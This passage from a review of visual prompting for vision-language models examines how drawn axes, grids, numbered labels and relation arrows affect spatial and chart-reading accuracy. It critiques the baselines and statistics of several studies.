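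The 2023 study came closer to a fair baseline in its flower pot example. The prompt described the origin, axis directions and table size, but GPT-4V still didn't give a position. This suggests that words alone weren't enough, although it was a single conversation. For the scored test, Liu and colleagues say that both conditions included the furniture's dimensions, but they don't say whether the prompts for the original pictures also described an origin and axes. If those prompts didn't, the baseline score of 0.29 has the same problem, although GPT-4V could still score above zero through lucky guesses or partial credit.

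### Coordinates supplied as text

The formula for a query in *3DAxisPrompt* has an input besides the question and the marked pictures:

answer = F(question, point cloud, overlay(images))

The point cloud in this formula is a text file with the coordinates of the scanned points. The researchers consider it essential because they found it too hard to put all of the 3D information into the pictures.

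When given depth images, GPT-4o recognised that they encoded distance but didn't combine the distance with the object's position in the image. With images from several angles, it produced 3D positions only when it also had the text file, even if the axes were drawn in.

Three flat views of the room did work without the file. This task is easier because the view from above is essentially a floor plan, from which the model can read x and y directly, and a side view adds the height. But in complex rooms, objects hid one another in these views and the answers were inaccurate, so the researchers switched to pictures from several angles, which meant relying on the file.

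GPT-4o mentioned the file in some of its replies. Asked about a white chair, it gave coordinates "based on the data from the text file". Asked about a bed, it said it was cross-referencing the scene data to find the relevant line. In another trial, the picture was only a block-style rendering of the room, and the description of the input doesn't mention axes. GPT-4o took a chair's position from the file in that trial too.

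A model can use the picture to decide which part of the file to look at, then copy a position from there. This can take some spatial skill, since the model has to match a letter in the image to a region of the scan, but it's very different from estimating the position from pixels.

GPT-4o stopped giving positions when the researchers removed the ticks from the axes, which suggests that it didn't just search the file. They also report that it could make sense of the file only when the picture had axes, although the block-style trial seems to be an exception. GPT-4o probably used both the file and the picture. The results don't include a comparison of axes with and without the file on the same 20 scenes, which would separate their effects.

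The same uncertainty applies to Claude's error of 0.022 to the box, which would be only 13 cm in a room whose largest coordinate is 6 m. The researchers suggest that Claude was better at reading the numbers on the axes, but it may also have been better at using the file.

### The DeepSeek-R1 result

*3DAxisPrompt* lists DeepSeek-R1 among the models whose 3D understanding the overlay improves. But R1 almost certainly couldn't see the overlay.

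DeepSeek-R1 appears to accept only text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, describes no image input and says that R1's base model was trained on plain web pages and e-books. When DeepSeek (2024) announced V3, the model family on which it built R1, it listed multimodal support as a future feature. The examples in DeepSeek's developer guide for its reasoning model contain only text messages. NVIDIA and AWS also host R1. NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1* lists the input type as text, and AWS calls R1 a text-to-text model. DeepSeek later added image input in an experimental V4 model, and its *Vision* guide now names a different model, deepseek-flash, as the one that accepts images.

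The researchers may have uploaded their pictures to DeepSeek's app without realizing that R1 might not receive the images themselves. DeepSeek's launch announcement lists "file upload & text extraction" as a feature, so R1 probably received only the text in each picture. That text could include the letters and the tick numbers, but not their positions relative to the furniture.

Even so, R1's errors were 0.304 to the centre and 0.173 to the box. Both are lower than Grok-3's and only about 0.04 higher than GPT-4o's with the same overlay. If R1 received the text file, it could have taken the room's dimensions from it and guessed near the middle, or used clusters of points to do a little better.

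This makes the R1 result a sort of accidental no-image control, a measure of how well a model can do without the picture. It suggests that a model can score moderately well on this test without any vision. The control is imperfect because R1 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways, and because the researchers might have used a service that passed the pictures to another model first. Whether or not they did, the result doesn't show that drawn axes bring out spatial ability in R1.

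### Finding objects, planning routes and moving a robot arm

The researchers also tried the overlay on practical tasks. Most of these tests had no comparison with unmarked pictures, so they show what the models could do with the overlay but not how much it helped.

The exception is ScanRefer, a dataset in which a system must find an object in a 3D scan from a description, such as a chair beside a particular table. The usual score is the share of answers whose 3D box overlaps the true box by at least 25%, measured as shared volume divided by combined volume. The comparison starts with LERF, which finds the parts of a scene that match a phrase. LLM-Grounder adds a language model, GPT-4, to plan the search and choose among the candidates.

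| System | At least 25% overlap | At least 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| LERF alone | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| LLM-Grounder with GPT-4 | 7.0% | 1.6% |
| Overlay with GPT-4o | 9.1% | 3.1% |
| Overlay with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| ScanRefer's own trained system | 35.2% | 20.7% |

The overlay systems beat LLM-Grounder by two or three points at the looser threshold, but they also used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 and added pictures of the scene. GPT-4o might have done as well with the same pictures and no axes. All of the overlay systems scored far below the system trained for the task.

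For route planning, the models had to describe a path through a scanned room, such as from the door to the bed. GPT-4o succeeded on 60 to 100% of attempts, depending on the route, and Claude on 80 to 100%. The averages over the five routes are 80% and 88%, although the paper lists 79% and 87%. Most failures came on routes through crowded places, such as one that had to go around several chairs.

The success rates are also uncertain. If the 80% for one route came from 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. A route from the door to the bed may not require accurate coordinates either, because a model that can identify an open path in the picture might plan it just as well without axes.

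The outdoor test used nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, and asked for the positions of vehicles and vegetation. GPT-4o's error to the centre was 0.306 for vehicles and 0.283 for vegetation, and Claude's errors were 0.214 and 0.196. The paper's text says the models located vehicles better, but both models had lower errors for vegetation.

For the robot test, the researchers turned colour and depth images into point clouds and asked the models for the actions of a robot arm. They judged that GPT-4o's instructions could complete 72.5% of grasping tasks and 62.5% of releasing tasks, compared with 83.4% and 71.9% for Claude's. The paper doesn't describe a robot carrying out the instructions or report the number of attempts. A rate of 72.5% isn't possible with 20 attempts that each either succeed or fail, so some scenes must have involved more than one attempt or received partial credit.

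### How the researchers explain the gains

*3DAxisPrompt* hypothesizes that the ticks give the model a single unit of measurement, the origin and directions serve as reference points, and the contours show exactly which part of the picture belongs to the object. It also compares the benefit of a nearby object's coordinates to human perception, since people read a position more easily when a known point is nearby.

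They support this by observing that GPT-4o could estimate distances between objects roughly from an unmarked picture, and more precisely when the picture had axes. This may be the most informative comparison in the paper, because these distances don't depend on the frame. It could show how much the overlay improves an answer the model can already attempt, which the missing scores in the main table can't. But the paper gives no numbers for the comparison.

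The researchers acknowledge that no single prompt is best for every 3D task. Accuracy drops sharply when objects are very small or have unclear boundaries. GPT-4o also struggles to read the axes when an object is far from them, which the researchers think is probably a limitation of the models rather than the method.

The method probably contributes to that last problem. The ticks are only on the axes, at the edges of the room, so a model has to trace lines from an object in the middle of the floor back to each axis. Because parallel floor lines generally converge in the picture, a line traced parallel to an axis in the image will usually reach the wrong tick. This error tends to grow with the object's distance from the axis, even if the model reads the numbers perfectly.

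## Which parts of an axis or grid help, and when they hurt

In October 2026, researchers released a benchmark that isolates the effect of drawn axes better than either founding study did. Each object consists of 10 to 15 connected unit cubes, and a program renders it from two opposite sides, with and without axes. The cubes, cameras and questions stay the same. The researchers ran twelve open-weight models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, five times each on 100 questions per task, or 300 for the projection task. The models answered without extended reasoning.

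| Task | Without axes (%) | With axes (%) | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the blocks | 29.1 | 27.7 | −1.4 | −3.98 to +1.13 |
| Does the object fit in a given box? | 58.8 | 54.7 | −4.1 | −5.85 to −2.42 |
| Count the colours | 27.1 | 26.4 | −0.7 | −2.60 to +1.30 |
| Count the blocks of each colour | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.72 to +0.20 |
| Is any column taller than three blocks? | 70.2 | 69.7 | −0.5 | −2.02 to +1.08 |
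| Name the commonest colours | 14.0 | 13.7 | −0.3 | −1.67 to +0.98 |
| Is any silhouette symmetric? | 58.2 | 57.0 | −1.2 | −3.00 to +0.62 |
| Count the floors | 55.8 | 53.9 | −1.9 | −4.00 to +0.27 |
| Do any touching blocks share a colour? | 53.0 | 52.7 | −0.3 | −1.97 to +1.30 |
| Pick out a flat projection of the object | 40.9 | 41.8 | +0.9 | +0.04 to +1.77 |
| Match three silhouettes to a view | 52.6 | 52.1 | −0.5 | −2.88 to +1.87 |

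Accuracy fell on ten of the eleven tasks, but most of the changes are too small to distinguish from chance in the choice of objects. Only two intervals exclude zero, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. If axes had no effect and the tasks were independent, there would still be a 43% chance that at least one of the eleven intervals excluded zero. The projection gain, whose interval starts at 0.04, could easily be due to chance, but the loss on the box task is much harder to explain that way.

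Some tasks also had little room to show an effect. The models almost never counted the blocks of each colour correctly, and their score on the symmetry question was about the 58% they would have got by always answering "no". The results are therefore good evidence that axes didn't help these models, but weaker evidence that axes generally harm them.

The researchers suggest that the losses may occur because the extra lines clutter the picture or because models struggle with any frame of reference other than the viewer's own. Their comparisons don't separate these two explanations. Axes also made it harder to match two views of the same object using image encoder outputs, perhaps because having the same lines in every picture makes different objects look more alike.

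Colouring the blocks worked better than adding axes:

| Task | Without colour (%) | With colour (%) | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the blocks | 29.2 | 31.8 | +2.6 | −0.28 to +5.65 |
| Count shared and unshared blocks of two objects | 0.2 | 3.7 | +3.5 | +1.75 to +5.58 |
| Pick out a flat projection of the object | 40.9 | 43.7 | +2.8 | +1.36 to +4.25 |
| Match three silhouettes to a view | 52.6 | 59.4 | +6.8 | +3.03 to +10.6 |
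| Pick out a projection of a scene with several shapes | 36.2 | 36.8 | +0.6 | −0.31 to +1.52 |

The largest gain came on a task where colour can identify the same part of an object in two pictures, much like a label. A red block, for example, is red from either side.

People don't reliably benefit from axes either. In the late 1990s, Theodore Branoff added coordinate axes to a mental-rotation test. In the Purdue Spatial Visualization Test, for example, a person sees an object before and after a turn, then picks the picture that shows a different object after the same turn. The axes didn't consistently improve accuracy and could slow people down. Related research found that an external axis helps when it lines up with the required turn, and that people otherwise tend to use a frame of reference based on the object itself. The models' results look similar, but the causes may differ.

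### Questions that need a frame

In the 2023 furniture study, drawn axes greatly raised GPT-4V's score, even without a scale. The new result doesn't contradict this, because the questions are different. Liu and colleagues asked for coordinates, which depend on an origin, a set of directions and a unit. Almost none of the block questions depend on any of these. The number of blocks in an object is the same wherever the origin is, and the blocks themselves provide the unit. In the box task, the model may turn the object to make it fit, so it doesn't matter which direction is x. Axes drawn on such a picture are lines that the model has to ignore, and the short prompt for counting blocks doesn't mention them.

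The projection task comes closer to needing axes. The model sees three flat outlines and has to say which one is, or isn't, a true projection of the object along x, y or z. Axes show those directions in the picture, so it makes sense that this was the only task on which they raised accuracy, but the gain of 0.9 points is too small to be strong evidence that they help.

One task does require a shared frame, and it is missing from the axis comparison for that reason. The model sees two objects and has to say how many block positions they have in common, without shifting or turning either one. This question has no definite answer without a common origin, so the pictures always include axes. With the axes in place and no colours, the models still got only 0.2% of the answers exactly right. Axes can therefore make a question answerable without making the model able to answer it. (The gain from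 colour on this task is hard to interpret, because the coloured version counts a block as shared only if its colour matches too, which changes the correct answers.)

All of these results come from fairly small models that answered without reasoning first. The researchers also tested four proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only on the standard pictures, so the tests don't show how those models respond to added axes.

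### Taking the ruler apart

A numbered axis combines several things, such as lines, numerals and the space the numerals sit in. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (Kaesberg, Yang et al., 2026) tested some of these separately on SPaRC, a set of puzzles based on the video game *The Witness*. The model has to find a path along the lines of a board from a start circle to an exit while obeying rules, such as passing through every dot or separating stones of different colours. The boards are flat and seen straight on, so the results are not evidence about depth or perspective, but they are still useful here because the answer is a list of coordinates.

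The comparison is also fairer than the one in *3DAxisPrompt*, where only the drawn axes showed the coordinate frame. The default text prompt for these puzzles defines (0, 0) as the top-left point, with x increasing to the right and y increasing downward, so a model that sees the unmarked board still has all the conventions it needs.

The researchers added marks in stages, with later boards building on earlier ones. These are the percentages of 500 puzzles that the three strongest models solved, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

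| Board | Qwen 3.5 397B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4 (11.4–17.6) | 8.2 (5.8–10.6) | 2.2 (1.0–3.6) |
| Letters marking start and exit | 32.6 (28.6–36.8) | 23.0 (19.4–26.8) | 9.2 (6.8–11.8) |
| Numbered rows and columns | 16.8 (13.6–20.2) | 12.0 (9.2–15.0) | 9.8 (7.2–12.4) |
| Both of these | 45.8 (41.4–50.2) | 35.0 (30.8–39.2) | 22.4 (18.8–26.2) |
| Coordinates in every cell | 47.8 (43.4–52.2) | 40.0 (35.8–44.4) | 25.0 (21.2–28.8) |
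| Symbols also written as words | 48.4 (44.0–52.8) | 37.6 (33.4–41.8) | 26.2 (22.4–30.2) |

For the largest Qwen model, numbering the rows and columns added only 2.4 points, and marking the start and exit added 18.2. Doing both added 31.4, well over the 20.6-point sum of the separate gains. The other two models show the same pattern, which probably arises because a path counts as correct only if all of it is right. In a separate recognition test on the original boards, the largest Qwen model identified just 48% of exits and mistook 38% of them for ordinary path, and numbered columns are of little use when the model has the wrong destination.

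Moving the numbers from the border into every cell added between 2 and 5 points, and the intervals overlap. On a flat board, reading a point's column number from the border only requires following a straight line up or down, which the stronger models apparently can do fairly well.

The marks mainly helped the models locate positions on the board. Averaged over the seven models tested, the share of paths joining the correct start and exit rose from 11.8% on the original board to around 90% with coordinates in every cell. The share of paths that stayed off the cells containing rule symbols showed no clear trend. Harder puzzles remained hard, and two weaker models, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2, scored below 1% on every version of the board.

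Long reasoning didn't make up for missing marks. The smaller Qwen model wrote roughly 31,000 to 50,000 tokens per puzzle on the original boards but solved only 8.2% of them. Gemma 4 31B gained 24 points from the best overlay while writing fewer than about 4,000 tokens per puzzle.

### Why a blank margin shifted the answers

When the program numbers the rows and columns, it also draws grid lines and adds a margin for the numerals. Kaesberg and colleagues separated these changes on the same 500 puzzles. One version had grid lines and equal margins on all sides. Another had grid lines and a blank space where the numerals would go.

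| Puzzles solved (%) | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Qwen 3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original board | 2.2 | 8.2 | 14.4 |
| Grid lines only | 4.8 | 8.4 | 15.8 |
| Grid lines and blank label margin | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Grid lines and printed numbers | 9.8 | 12.0 | 16.8 |

Grid lines alone made little difference. A blank margin cut the two Qwen models' scores by more than two thirds, even though it left the board unchanged.

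The errors suggest that the models counted the blank margin as part of the board. With the blank margin, they placed the start or exit exactly one step from its true position in 17 to 46% of cases, compared with 4 to 5% when the numbers were there. If a model treats a strip on the left as column 0, it reports every point in column 2 as being in column 3. The path can then have the right shape and still be entirely wrong. With grid lines alone, Gemma still made this one-step error in 35% of cases, and the Qwen models made it in 6 to 14%.

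With the margin held constant, printing the numbers raised the largest Qwen model's score by 12.4 points, from 4.4% to 16.8%, but 10 of those points only offset the drop caused by the margin. For Gemma, only 0.6 of the 8.2 points offset such a drop, so the numbers themselves probably did help it. Comparing a plain picture with one that has a labelled border measures the combined effect of the labels and the border.

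With coordinates in every cell, rotating the board lowered the largest Qwen model's accuracy at recognising symbols by 33.4 points and Gemma's by 16.2. The researchers think that the rotated coordinates add clutter and no longer match the model's usual reading order. They call the overlay a liability in this setting, which is fair for recognising symbols, but the puzzle scores fell by only 9.0 and 3.8 points. The largest Qwen model still solved about 39% of the rotated boards with coordinates, compared with 14.4% of upright boards without them. With coordinates, lower resolution barely changed either model's puzzle score, while lower contrast lowered the largest Qwen model's score by 2.0 points and Gemma's by 3.4, almost as much as rotation lowered Gemma's.

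Drawing the overlays requires information about the board, such as the location of the exit, and the researchers acknowledge that the improvements are partly by construction. They restrict their claims to SPaRC and describe the overlays as diagnostic tools, not a general prompting method. They did not test any closed frontier models.

### Lines and dots without a ruler

Grid lines did more in a test on charts, which already have numbered axes. In *Spatial Priming Outperforms Semantic Prompting*, Lazarev, Sedov and Galkin (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro to recover the data behind 23 computer-generated line charts. They then repeated the task with the same prompt after drawing 50 faint vertical and 50 faint horizontal lines across each chart. They don't mention any coordinates printed on the grid, so the only scale came from the chart itself.

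The error measure divides the gap between the extracted and true values by the average of their sizes, so reading 12 where the truth is 10 gives an error of about 18%. With the grid, the average error fell from 25.5% to 19.5%, and its standard deviation across charts fell from 26.0 to 14.6. A single chart that improved by 100 points would account for more than 4 points of this 6-point drop, and the results without the grid included an extreme outlier. The significance test (p = 0.03) is less sensitive to outliers because it ranks the differences between charts. The improvement is probably real for these charts, but its size is uncertain.

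Lazarev and colleagues think that the grid helps the model locate points. This is plausible, since a faint vertical line could help it trace a point on a curve down to the numbered axis. Grid lines alone made very little difference on the puzzle boards, perhaps because they led to no numbers, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this. The chart test also used only one grid density, which the researchers chose by judgment, and they expect a smaller gain on real charts. Despite its title, the paper gives no scores for the "semantic" methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step. It says only that they produced no significant improvement in preliminary tests.

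*Scaffolding Coordinates to Promote Vision-Language Coordination in Large Multi-Modal Models* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier method, Scaffold prompting, which is the overlay of coordinate-labelled dots mentioned above. It has six rows of six dots and no ruler. For single pictures, the model also receives the unmarked original. The model is prompted to give the nearest coordinates whenever it mentions an important object, to use them to work out spatial relations, and to search the picture region by region.

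Across 11 benchmarks, GPT-4V's average score rose from 45.7 to 55.3, compared with 48.8 when the prompt just asked for step-by-step reasoning. On 60 questions about the positions of objects, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 75.0%.

The dots probably helped by giving the model names for rough places in the image, not by letting it measure positions. In a smaller test with 150 questions, accuracy was 69.0% without the overlay, 79.3% with coordinate pairs and 77.0% with letters in place of the numbers, so letters produced about three quarters of the gain. Shifting the dots at random, typically by a quarter of the spacing between them, left the gain intact. Rough place names are enough for a question such as whether a bench is to the left of a plant, even when the dots are slightly out of position.

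Lei and colleagues also added the dots and changed the instructions at the same time. On a test of finding small details in large pictures, GPT-4V failed to give a valid answer 71.3% of the time with step-by-step prompting and 26.2% with the dots. The share of correct answers rose from 21.7% to 31.3%. The instruction to search region by region could explain some of the improvement even without the dots.

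### How a length and a scale become a number

A model may give the right value without using the scale as a person would. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, looked for direct evidence inside two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. The models had to read the exact height of one bar in a chart, which resembles reading a chair's height from a vertical axis.

Their method, activation patching, copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. Suppose that two charts differ only in the height of one bar, which is worth 20 in the first and 25 in the second. The researchers run the model on the first chart and save the states of the image tokens that cover the bar. They then run it on the second chart, replace the corresponding states with the saved ones, and see how far the model's preference moves back from 25 to 20. They measure this as

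restoration = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

where each term is the log probability of the original answer minus that of the altered answer. A value of 1 means that the patch fully restores the original preference, and 0 means that it has no effect.

The area around the top of the bar, where the two charts differ, had the most influence for its size. Patching it gave a restoration of 0.78 in Qwen and 0.94 in InternVL, compared with 0.33 and 0.49 for the rest of the bar, which covers about twice as many tokens.

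The most relevant experiment for drawn scales used sets of four charts, combining two bar heights with two axis scales. One set could have these correct answers:

| | Normal scale | Doubled scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter bar | 20 | 40 |
| Taller bar | 25 | 50 |

The researchers ran each model on the chart whose answer is 20, replacing the states at the bar with those from the 25 chart and the states at the axis with those from the 40 chart. If the model combines height and scale, it should rank 50 highest, even though neither donor chart has that answer. InternVL ranked 50 above the other three answers in 99.6% of 500 sets, and Qwen did so in 90.8%. When both groups of states came from the 50 chart, both models ranked 50 highest in 99.6% of sets.

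This is strong evidence that both models use the bar and the axis as separate inputs and combine them, at least when they read the chart correctly. Qwen's lower figure suggests that its states also carry some information about the rest of the chart they came from. But the researchers kept only sets in which both models had answered correctly on all four charts, fewer than half of those generated. The charts also had a fixed layout, a vertical axis starting at zero and no perspective.

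The models handled changes to the axis scale less reliably than other changes to a chart. When the researchers changed a bar's height or swapped the legend or the labels under the bars, each model answered both the original and the altered chart correctly at least 95% of the time. When they changed the axis scale, this fell to 72.0% for Qwen and 85.0% for InternVL.

### When a model can use a drawn scale

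A drawn scale can help only if the question depends on it. The model then has to locate the right point, find the matching position on the axis, read the numbers there and combine them with that position. Niu and colleagues show that even small models can do the last step on simple charts, so a failure to measure a chair or a room is unlikely to come from that step alone. Models read the numbers less reliably, and weak models may fail too early in this sequence for the scale to help.

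These flat pictures probably differ most from a 3D scene in how the model matches an object to its position on an axis. On a puzzle board or a chart, the model can go straight across or straight down to the axis. For a cup in the middle of a room, it has to find the point on the floor beneath the cup, then follow a line whose direction in the picture depends on the camera. None of the flat experiments tested this, so their gains may not carry over to axes drawn in a room.

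Printing numbers throughout the picture removes the problem on a puzzle board, where the model still has to find the path. But if the question asks for an object's coordinates, printing them beside the object reveals the answer. A numbered grid across the floor would be a compromise, since the model could read a nearby number but would still have to work out where the object meets the floor and how high it is. Comparing this grid with the same axes at the edge of the room would show how much of the error comes from carrying positions from the axes to the object.

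## Numbered labels on objects and across views

Numbered labels are most useful when a picture contains several similar objects, such as five matching chairs, and the question is about one of them. Set-of-Mark, a labelling method from Yang and colleagues, numbers every object that software can find in an image.

### How Set-of-Mark places its numbers

Segmentation software first divides the image into regions, ideally one for each object. Each region then gets a unique mark, usually a number, often with a coloured mask or box. Letters work better on an image that is already full of numbers, such as a page of arithmetic.

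The obvious place for a number is the centre of its region, but this can go wrong. Suppose a tabletop covers 120 by 60 pixels and a laptop covers 40 by 40 pixels in the middle of it. The two regions have the same centre, so both numbers would land on the laptop. The placement algorithm avoids this in four steps:

1. Sort the regions by area, smallest first.
2. Remove from each region any pixels that belong to a smaller one.
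3. For each remaining pixel, calculate the distance to the nearest edge of the region.
4. Put the number where that distance is greatest.

The algorithm labels the laptop first, placing the number in the middle. It then cuts the laptop out of the tabletop, leaving a frame whose widest parts are the 40-pixel strips on the left and right. The tabletop's number goes in one of these strips, 20 pixels from the edge. If a region is so small that its number would hide it, the tool moves the number slightly to the side.

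GPT-4V still makes mistakes with numbered labels. When the researchers asked it which number marked the person in one photograph, it gave the number of the person's backpack, which lay over the upper body.

The user can put the numbers in the question, for example by asking whether the fruit in region 3 would fit in the bowl in region 2. An ordinary question works too, because GPT-4V often used the numbers in its answers without being told to. The program stores the outline of each region, so it can match an answer of "7" to an exact shape in the image.

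### What the 2023 results compared

Yang and colleagues had no API for GPT-4V and entered the pictures into ChatGPT by hand, so their samples were small. The scores below are out of 100, but each kind of task uses its own measure.

| Task and dataset | Images | Objects | GPT-4V with labels | Best specialist system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name each region (COCO) | 100 | 567 | 75.7 | 80.7 |
| Name each region (ADE20K) | 100 | 488 | 63.4 | 23.4 |
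| Put a box around a described object (RefCOCOg) | 100 | 177 | 86.4 | 86.1 |
| Outline a described object (RefCOCOg) | 100 | 177 | 75.6 | 67.2 |
| Match phrases to objects (Flickr30K) | 100 | 274 | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| Follow objects through a video (DAVIS) | 71 | 157 | 78.8 | 75.6 |

These were impressive results for a general-purpose model in 2023, but some of the differences are too small to matter. The 86.4 was measured on 177 objects, which gives it a margin of error of about five points either way, and the 86.1 comes from a different, larger sample.

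The box task is the only one with a score for GPT-4V without labels. The rise from 25.7 without labels to 86.4 with them is the best-known evidence for Set-of-Mark, but the two conditions required different kinds of answer. Without labels, GPT-4V had to write the coordinates of a box that overlapped the true one by at least half. With labels, it only had to pick a number, because the segmentation software had already outlined the objects. If GPT-4V recognised the right object but misplaced the box, it could fail without labels and succeed with them.

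The result shows that the coordinate test greatly understated how well GPT-4V could identify the object a phrase described. It is much weaker evidence that labels improved GPT-4V's ability to locate objects. A fairer baseline would have listed the coordinates of the same candidate boxes in the text prompt.

When the researchers replaced the software's outlines with the correct ones, the outlining score rose from 75.6 to 90.1. They traced most of the remaining failures to ambiguous or incorrect dataset annotations, so GPT-4V apparently chose the right region almost every time.

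### Labels that lowered scores

Yang and colleagues also reported that only GPT-4V could use the marks. Their evidence was limited to some examples tried on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, both of which could hardly interpret the numbers. They suggested that GPT-4V benefited from its scale and from labelled figures and charts in its training data, but acknowledged that this was speculation.

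Wan, Cho and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test on open models in *Contrastive Region Guidance*. They added numbers and masks to the 303 image questions in the ViP-Bench benchmark and reworded the questions to refer to the numbers. Each cell shows the score before and after these changes.

| Model | Average | Relations between objects | Reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.2 → 41.2 | 50.5 → 34.3 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
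| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 45.0 → 42.0 | 45.6 → 31.1 | 28.7 → 41.1 |
| ViP-LLaVA-13B | 48.6 → 41.8 | 49.3 → 41.1 | 22.7 → 19.1 |

ViP-LLaVA, whose developers had trained it to follow drawn marks such as boxes and arrows, had the largest average drop, 6.8 points. The benchmark's standard pictures already have a box around the relevant object, so the "before" scores are also for marked pictures. ViP-LLaVA may have done worse because the test replaced a familiar kind of mark with an unfamiliar one.

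Wan and colleagues suggest that the labels failed because LLaVA models read printed text poorly. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't fit all the results. When the pictures had labels, LLaVA-1.6-34B's score for reading text rose by 12 points, yet its score for relations fell by 14.5.

Their test on What'sUp, a set of 820 pictures of two household objects, also points to other causes. LLaVA-1.6-34B's accuracy on individual pictures fell from 86.8% with no marks, the baseline this time, to 84.2% with coloured masks, 82.2% with boxes and 77.9% with numbered masks. The boxes and coloured masks contain no text, so weak reading can't explain why they lowered the score.

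Labels also could add little to these pictures. If the only objects are a chair and a bowl, "the bowl" is already a clear name, and a number on the bowl hides part of it. *VeriWorld* (2026) found something similar in a 3D environment, where readable numbers helped most models when there were nine similar boxes but often hurt performance when there was only one.

Wan and colleagues got much better results by a different route. Their method runs the model twice, once on the original picture and once with the relevant objects blacked out, then scores each possible next word as

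score = 2 × (score with the original) − (score with the objects blacked out)

Discounting answers that the model would give without seeing the objects raised LLaVA-1.6-34B's average on ViP-Bench from 45.0 to 56.1 and its score for relations from 45.6 to 61.6, with no further training. The model could therefore answer many of the questions that it got wrong with labels, so when a model does badly with numbered labels, the labels may be the problem.

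### Drawing the relations as well

By 2026, labels sometimes helped small open models, but they helped more when the overlay also showed how the objects were related. In *Graph-of-Mark*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) drew arrows between labelled objects, with or without words such as "left_of" or "in_front_of" on the arrows.

Three detection programs find the objects, and a fourth outlines them. The method chooses a direction by comparing the centres of two objects' boxes. If the vertical gap is at least as large as the horizontal one, the relation is "above" or "below"; otherwise it is "left_of" or "right_of". The method uses a separate depth-estimation model to determine which object is in front. It then keeps the objects that the question mentions and up to three relations for each, giving priority to the kinds of relation in the question.

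The researchers tested three models on 1,000 images from each dataset, with about three or four questions per image.

| Model and dataset | Plain image (%) | Masks only (%) | Masks and numbers (%) | Best version with arrows (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, GQA | 56.2 | 53.8 | 56.9 | 63.2 |
| Gemma-3 4B, VQAv1 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 63.8 | 74.2 |
| Gemma-3 4B, VQAv2 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 59.0 | 71.9 |
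| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, GQA | 61.6 | 53.2 | 61.8 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, VQAv1 | 77.7 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, VQAv2 | 73.8 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 80.5 |
| LlamaV-o1 11B, GQA | 60.2 | 61.9 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| LlamaV-o1 11B, VQAv1 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 83.2 |
| LlamaV-o1 11B, VQAv2 | 75.1 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 83.6 |

Numbered masks alone barely helped Gemma and LlamaV, and they lowered Qwen's score on VQAv1 by 12 points. The numbers didn't cause that drop, since Qwen scored just as low with unnumbered masks. On GQA, adding numbers fully reversed the drop caused by the masks. The coloured masks probably hid details that Qwen needed.

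The arrows helped every model, but mostly when they were labelled with words. On VQAv1, Qwen scored about 78% with unlabelled arrows, almost the same as with the plain image, and 81 to 83% with labelled ones. The paper's text reports that the version without relation words generally did best on these questions, but a version with relation words has the top score in all nine rows of its table.

These words can be very close to the answer. One question is whether a potted plant is below an oven. If the overlay has an arrow between the two labeled "above", the model can answer by reading the label instead of comparing positions.

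Reading doesn't fully explain the results, though. With Gemma, drawing the relations on the image beat listing them in the prompt by up to 10 points. Frisoni and colleagues conclude that the drawing activates reasoning abilities the model already has. Alternatively, a list containing "chair_1" may be hard to use when nothing in the picture shows which chair that is.

The method also defines direction in two dimensions. If two balls are on a flat floor, one 3 m from the camera and the other directly behind it at 6 m, the farther ball appears higher in the picture, so the rule classes it as "above" the nearer one. The depth model would correctly class it as "behind", but the program keeps only one relation for each pair. The arrow can therefore show "above" even though both balls are on the floor.

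When the task was to pick the number labeling a described object, the arrows added only about two points. Too many marks also reduced the benefit. The overlay worked best with 3 to 10 objects and 4 to 16 relations.

### The same number in every view

When a question is about several photographs of one room, the model has to recognise the same object in different photographs, such as a chair that appears on the left of the first and on the right of the third. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that this is hard for at least some models. Labelling an object with the same number wherever it appears can remove part of this difficulty.

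Liu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Coarse Correspondences Boost Spatial-Temporal Reasoning in Multimodal Language Model*, tested this idea. (They are a different team from the Liu and Dong who introduced drawn axes.) Their method has four steps:

1. A tracking program follows objects through the whole video and gives each one an identity.
2. The program keeps only a few evenly spaced frames, often four or eight.
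3. It ranks objects by how many of these frames they appear in, breaks ties by total area, and keeps the top few.
4. It draws a red circle with a white number on each chosen object, at the average position of the object's pixels.

For example, suppose a chair appears in all four frames, and a lamp and a rug each appear in three. If the program keeps two objects, it will label the chair and the rug, because the rug covers more of the picture than the lamp. The placement rule is cruder than Set-of-Mark's, since the average position of an L-shaped sofa can lie on the floor beside it.

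| Test | Model | Frames | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanQA, questions about scanned rooms | GPT-4V | 8 | 59.6 | 79.2 |
| ScanQA | GPT-4o | 4 | 72.2 | 87.0 |
| OpenEQA, questions about a tour of a building | GPT-4V | 8 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| OpenEQA | GPT-4o | 4 | 49.4 | 59.1 |
| EgoSchema, questions about three-minute videos | GPT-4V | 8 | 64.2 | 67.4 |
| EgoSchema | GPT-4o | 8 | 67.2 | 73.2 |
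| R2R, following directions indoors | GPT-4o | one per step | 12 | 23 |

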